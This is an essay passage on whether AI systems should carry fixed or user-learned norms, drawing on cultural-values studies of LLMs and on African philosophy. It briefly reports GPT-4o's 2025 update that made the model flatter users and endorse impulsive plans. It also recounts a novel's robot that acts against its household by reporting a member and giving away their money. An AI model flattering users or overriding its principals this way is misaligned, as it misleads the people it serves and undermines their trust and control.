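If the calculator's reasoning covered consent and individual rights but included little about obligations to neighbours, people might appeal to ubuntu less often, even if nobody forbade it. Herzog supports his warning with thought experiments rather than observations of users. The warning hardly applies to the German search filter, which gave no moral advice, but it is more relevant to software that people ask what they should do.

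### The values of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep the norms they acquired in training unless their developers train them further. To users, they therefore resemble fixed-rule agents, although nobody wrote most of those norms down.

Researchers can compare a model's answers with surveys of what people in different countries believe. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of five GPT models, all of which expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In later versions, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but the models still defaulted to Western values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched opinion well in only a few countries,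 and that changing the language of the prompt could shift their answers significantly.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from the advice it gives a troubled user. Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as a newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up her career, or the eldest child of ageing parents who has a job offer abroad. The study covered ten countries. Prompts were in English or the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

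Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with national averages from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. For Nigeria, the only African country in the study, it was 1.85 points more individualist, while for Japan it was 0.43 points more collectivist.

These gaps are less reliable than they look. The study reports scores on divorce of exactly 1 for Nigeria and exactly 5 for Japan, which it describes as the ends of the survey's response scale. Those scores would require every respondent in each country to have given the same extreme answer. Some of the labels also seem wrong. The study uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce and question 71 to measure deference to authority. In the survey's seventh-wave questionnaire, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and question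 71 is about confidence in the government. The benchmark for the marriage dilemmas may therefore have little to do with marriage.

The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey. They averaged between 3.8 and 4.2 for Nigeria, depending on how the prompt identified the user, and between 4.1 and 4.4 for Germany, so Nigerians and Germans got rather similar advice. For India the averages were close to 3, the neutral point, which shows that the models can adapt. However, the AI judges may share the bias they were used to detect, and their ratings agreed only moderately.

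Even with a perfect measurement, a developer would still have to decide what to do. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to give up her career may be asking because she disagrees with her husband's family, and a model that followed the national average might give her the family's answer. Jeripity Venkata accepts that the results describe how models behave and don't establish what users in those countries want.

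Some developers now write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. This is the deliberate choice of norms that Nagenborg expected, and people in any country can read the constitution and object to it. Jeripity Venkata suggests that training on written principles of individual autonomy helps to explain Claude's individualist advice. But GPT-5.4, which another company makes, differed from the survey figures by 0.92 points, close to Claude's 0.89. The study also mentions English-language training text and human raters from individualist societies, which could have influenced both models.

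A constitution also does not bind Claude the way the prime directives bind RoboCop. Anthropic has to train the model to follow it, and the model's answers also depend on everything else it has learned. In Jeripity Venkata's test, when users named the same country, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English (by 0.14 points on average), although the written principles were the same. A user in Lagos could therefore agree with the whole constitution and still not be able to predict from it what advice she would get about her marriage.

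## Does a machine that learns its user's norms solve the problem?

An adaptive agent, which can create or change its own norms, seems to escape the charge of digital imperialism because its user, rather than someone in a rich country, teaches it how to treat nudity or gossip. Nagenborg says only that such an agent "might be seen as an alternative". He warns that users may train it badly. He also asks, without answering, what distinguishes a moral norm from a legal one, and what the agent should do when its user finds a task morally necessary but the law forbids it.

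Machine ethicists have built few agents of this kind. Reiter and colleagues report in *Artificial Moral Agents: Should Machines Take Ethical Responsibility?* (2025) that almost all computational models of moral reasoning assume the user cannot influence the output, and that hardly any allow for cultural differences. Commercial chatbots come closer to what Nagenborg had in mind, since many store what users tell them.

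### Bad users and ordinary ones

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to answer enquiries about his flats and teaches it to turn away applicants with foreign names, a norm it learns perfectly. If the developers want it to refuse, they have to build in a rule against discrimination that the landlord cannot remove. In that respect it becomes a fixed-rule agent, and people can again ask who chose the rule. If the developers build in no such rules, the agent will follow any owner's norms, however bad they are.

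A sensible compromise is to build in a few prohibitions and let users teach the machine the rest. That would shrink the problem, since a ban on fraud is easier to defend in both Lagos and Munich than a rule about nudity. People would still disagree about which prohibitions to include. Some would want to prohibit unequal treatment of sons and daughters, while others regard that as a family's own business.

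Reiter and colleagues observe that even if nobody can teach a machine "correct morality", people can teach it to behave unethically on purpose. They also report a worry that people who delegate a moral decision feel more distant from its victims. The landlord may find it easier to let software reject a family than to reject them himself on the phone.

Users who mean no harm can still make an agent worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and within days it withdrew the update because the model had become too agreeable. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had said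 that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

ChatGPT learned from the ratings of many people, whereas Nagenborg imagines an agent that adjusts to its own user. The incident is still relevant to his idea, because a rating records whether someone liked an answer. A man may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that helps him write his brother a furious letter, then regret the letter a week later. An agent that learned his norms from his ratings would get them wrong, even by his own standards.

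### Two teachers and one agent

In an invented household in Accra, Adwoa and her adult daughter Esi share an assistant that answers messages and makes payments from a joint account. Relatives often write to ask for money. Adwoa tells the assistant to send something each time, and praises it when it does. Esi, who is saving for college and pays part of her wages into the account, tells it to refuse politely and corrects it when it pays. One afternoon, when neither woman can be reached, a cousin writes that he needs money for a hospital bill.

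The assistant has plenty of data about each woman's preferences. It could follow the majority of its past instructions, but then Adwoa would get her way simply because she is at home more and gives more instructions. It could send half the sum, but that would leave the bill unpaid and still break Esi's rule. Keeping a separate profile for each woman would work if one of them had made the request, but it comes from the cousin, who has the most to lose and has taught the assistant nothing.

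The assistant has the instructions but not the reasons behind them. Adwoa may send money because the cousin's father once paid her school fees, so that refusing would be ungrateful. Esi may refuse because she promised the college a deposit by Friday, or because she finds this cousin tiresome. Esi's corrections would look the same in either case, although only the promise gives her anything like a moral claim on the money. A better learner could ask both women for their reasons and record the answers. It would then need some way to compare a debt of gratitude with a promise, and it cannot get that by counting instructions, since the instructions conflict.

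An assistant that knows what each person wants will make fewer blunders, and on most days nobody disagrees. But whoever writes the rule for when people do disagree decides whose preferences count and how much. If that person works for a company in California, digital imperialism has returned in a less visible form.

### Telling a moral norm from a legal one

Now suppose Adwoa has diabetes, and a neighbour who has run out of insulin asks her for some. Adwoa tells the assistant to arrange the delivery. Sharing prescription medicine is illegal in many countries, but she thinks it would be wrong to let the neighbour go without. Nagenborg describes this kind of conflict. The assistant has learned that Adwoa obeys the law and helps her neighbours, but her past behaviour may not show which matters more to her when she can't do both.

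To handle the case, the assistant would at least have to classify the two norms as different kinds. A parliament can repeal the medicines law, but it can't make it right to abandon a neighbour. This contrast only shows what a moral norm is not, and an engineer would want a test for what it is. Two obvious candidates are whether the user would apply the norm to everybody and whether she can defend it with reasons instead of appealing to authority.

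Agulanna (2007), in *Moral Thinking in Traditional African Society*, describes how Western scholars used those two tests to deny that African societies had a true morality. They said African codes were not universal, since they treated insiders and outsiders differently, and not rational, since they rested on custom, religion and magic. One of them, E. W. Smith, called the result "taboo morality".

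Agulanna first answers the charge about outsiders by saying that every moral rule has exceptions, such as killing in self-defence. This reply is weak, because an exception for self-defence can apply to everybody equally, while a rule that protects only insiders does not. His second reply is much better. European colonists also treated their own people differently from the people they ruled, so if the test disqualifies African morality, it disqualifies European morality too.

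Agulanna's examples from Igbo, a language of Nigeria, are hard to classify as either moral or religious. *Ime nso-ala* means to do something abominable that pollutes the earth. The Igbo regard the land as sacred and as the home of their ancestors, so such an act offends the ancestors and is also morally bad. Agulanna also quotes the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, for whom morals in the broad sense include customs and taboos as well as strictly ethical rules. An assistant trained to separate morality from religion might classify an Igbo user's most serious prohibitions as "religious customs" and give them less weight than she does.

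So the test that was supposed to make an adaptive agent moral could reflect one culture's idea of morality. Nagenborg can accept this objection more easily than most machine ethicists, because he proposes no test, only a dialogue about what the test might be. The history Agulanna describes is a good reason not to let one side look for the test alone. The drawback is that Nagenborg offers no rule to developers who need one soon.

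### The African contribution

Nagenborg ends by treating this difficulty as an opportunity. If nobody knows what separates a moral agent from "just a learning agent", African philosophers have as much standing to answer as anyone, and Africa appears in the discussion as more than a victim of Western technology. He adds that digital imperialism is still an ethical issue. His only evidence for the wealth of African thought on the subject is a reference to the Nigerian philosopher Godwin Sogolo's *Foundations of African Philosophy* (1993), from page 129 on, and he doesn't say what Sogolo argues there.

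In an earlier chapter, *On the Autonomy of the Moral Agent*, Sogolo (1987) distinguishes philosophers who study the structure of moral judgments from those who study the person who makes them. He thinks the best way to understand morality is to start with the person. In a note, he describes Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* as an account of people as machines manipulated by their genes, with no control over their moral actions. The chapter is six years older than the book, so we can't tell from it which ideas Nagenborg had in mind. But its starting point suits his question, because a list of the norms an assistant has learned describes its judgments, and we could know the whole list without knowing whether anything in the assistant counts as a moral agent.

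Later philosophers have supplied what Nagenborg only pointed to. In a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, edited by Okyere-Manu (2021), Thaddeus Metz of the University of Pretoria argues against programming machines to maximise utility. Such machines would aim for the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone, where "good" means pleasure, satisfied preferences or positive emotions. Metz regards this approach as characteristically Western and raises four objections to it from values common in sub-Saharan thought.

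Metz first appeals to human dignity. A self-driving car should not run over a pedestrian, even to get two dying passengers to the hospital in time. He also believes that peoples have rights as groups. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals for a much larger population, a utility-maximising weapon might side with the enslavers. Under the principle of family first, a household robot should, at least by default, save the mother of the family before a visitor, even if she is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy. Finally, people should be free to sacrifice themselves. A parent may set a care robot to rescue a sickly child first in a fire, even if the parent's own survival would do slightly more good overall.

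As Metz recognises, two of these objections are not especially African, since followers of Kant also accept human dignity and self-sacrifice. Group rights and the family-first principle are more distinctive, but the latter needs limits. Metz says it would be patently unjust for officials to use public jobs and money to benefit their families, so a robot in a ministry should not follow the rule he gives to the robot at home. In Adwoa's household, the principle favours the cousin over a stranger, but it doesn't decide between the cousin and Esi.

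Metz also gives a reason to distrust adaptive agents, although he does not discuss them. He rejects the idea that technology should follow whatever values most people in a society hold, because majorities can be wrong, as Americans were about slavery in the nineteenth century. An agent that learned its norms from the people around it in Georgia in 1850 would have learned to accept slavery. Metz draws on African ethics because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has something to teach outsiders. On this view, African ethics offers arguments that may be right anywhere, not just values for machines used in Africa.

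The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more interested in who does the teaching. In *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022), he argues that robots for individualistic societies respond to the wishes and commands of individuals. A robot in an ubuntu setting would receive its goals from the group, perhaps through individuals, and would act because "we" think something has to be done. The hardware might be identical, but people would use the robot, program it and let it learn differently.

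This shows that the idea of an agent that learns from "its user" presupposes that one person has the authority to set the norms, a moral view that many families do not share. Coeckelbergh's alternative would suit Adwoa and Esi better in one way, because it treats the money as a matter for the family. It helps less if the family has not decided what it thinks. "What we think" may then turn out to be what the eldest person thinks, and Esi could lose every argument about her own wages.

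Coeckelbergh denies that his approach means anything goes, and he allows both communities and moral philosophers to criticise what a robot does. He also recognises that a Western author who borrows ubuntu may romanticise it, and he wants people from ubuntu cultures to have a say in how designers interpret it. He concludes that the West probably needs ubuntu robots most, since they might correct its individualism. This goes further than Nagenborg, who hopes Africa will contribute to the discussion but does not say that Europeans should change how they live.

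### Agents and persons

Much of the recent African work on AI is about moral standing, whereas Nagenborg's paper is about moral agency. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. Something has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral standing but is not yet a moral agent. Metz sees no need to treat machines as agents, since he regards them as tools whose designers are responsible for them.

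Wareham (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, separates two meanings of "person" that are easily confused. In the threshold sense, a person is anyone with the high standing that people normally give to human beings. In the other sense, more common in African thought, personhood is a moral achievement that one can fail to reach. President Kaunda of Zambia reportedly confused his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", which he meant as high praise.

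Wareham asks whether AI could be a person in the threshold sense, using a theory that Metz developed from African ideas about harmony. The theory requires the capacity for communal relationships. The AI must be able to think of itself as part of a "we" and care how others fare, and ordinary human beings must be able to identify with it in return. Wareham thinks a machine could in principle meet both conditions. People already treat robots as companions and feel for the androids in *Blade Runner*. If a machine consistently seemed to care, he would accept it as a person, because wrongly denying someone's standing is worse than wrongly granting it.

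That argument should not be applied to agency. If a bank wrongly treats its software as a responsible agent, its managers may escape blame for a loan that the software unfairly refused. Wareham's confidence in appearances also looks less justified now. He relies on an estimate that an unthinking machine could pass as human in conversation only by storing more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. That may be true of a machine that looks up stored replies, but chatbots now produce convincing sympathy without any such store. Whether or not they have inner lives, training on users' approval is a simpler explanation of the sympathy than a capacity to care.

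Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, compare two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is the companion of a sick girl named Josie and becomes a loved and loyal member of the household. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient, reasons brilliantly about morality, and lives with Miranda and her partner. He discovers that Miranda lied in court to convict the man who had raped her best friend. He reports her, and she goes to prison. He also gives the money he has earned for the couple to charity, and Miranda's partner finally attacks him with a hammer.

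Jecker and her co-authors set out an ubuntu standard under which a person needs the capacity to commune with others and social virtues such as loyalty and generosity. Klara meets this standard but Adam does not, whereas standard Kantian and utilitarian views would count Adam as a person and leave Klara's case uncertain. Jecker and her co-authors still say that people should save a human before a robot, other things being equal, even if a future Klara related to humans better than humans do.

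They sometimes conflate the two meanings of personhood. They write that, on many African accounts, a human being who fails to become a person lacks full moral status. Wareham says he knows of nobody who would withdraw people's rights because of a failure of character, and he points out that African theories impose strong duties to help such people improve. His version is easier to defend, because if full moral status depended on social virtue, a surly hermit would have a weaker claim to be rescued than a charming neighbour.

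The comparison is about standing, but it also suggests an answer to Nagenborg's question about agency. Adam chooses the legal norm over loyalty to his household, which Jecker and her co-authors see as a lack of mercy. They would expect a moral agent to notice how a rule affects the people around it, including the small boy the couple had hoped to adopt. Klara is learning to behave like Josie so that she can replace her if Josie dies, but she comes to believe that the plan could never have worked, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. A perfect copy of a user's habits would still leave out the user's place among other people. Loyalty isn't enough either, since most people would want a gangster's assistant to call the police even if it were devoted to the gang.

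### Who would take part in the dialogue?

Agulanna takes Igbo ethics as representative of all traditional Africa, mainly because he knows it well. Frohmann (2007) gives reason to question this generalization. In *Assembling an African Information Ethics*, printed directly after Nagenborg's essay in the 2007 volume, he doubts that "African" names a coherent body of thought that could simply be added to information ethics. He expects to find controversies in Africa, as everywhere else. He also asks why an African information ethics should need African philosophy more urgently than a European one needs European philosophy. He does not mention Nagenborg, but his doubts would also apply to a dialogue between "Africa" and "the West" about moral agents.

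Frohmann is equally wary of universal values, and he illustrates why with a case from north-eastern Uganda. In the early 1990s donors gave aid to women's groups in villages there in the name of gender equality. The women found that the aid left their husbands feeling shut out, and the men drank more and withdrew from family life. The couples improved matters through a series of conversations, and the women brought the men into their organisations without any outsider lecturing them on human rights. The people who had to live with the norm worked out what it would mean, although one could object that the women kept the peace at home by sharing what had been theirs. An agent that had learned only the women's preferences, or only the donors' principle, would not have found their solution.

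According to Frohmann, the organisers of the Pretoria conference divided the academics into working groups and asked each to write two sentences on a set topic for a declaration on information ethics in Africa. The groups wrote more than that, but a small group of organisers ignored their work in the final draft. AI companies could treat African philosophers the same way, by consulting them at length about moral agency and then releasing the product already planned.

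Frohmann would rather begin with small problems, even ones that arise in a single village, and the problem facing Adwoa's assistant is small enough. The assistant could hold the payment, tell the cousin that it has to ask, and show both women his message that evening with a note that their instructions conflict. They might find that they disagree less than their instructions suggest, but the hospital might not wait until the evening.
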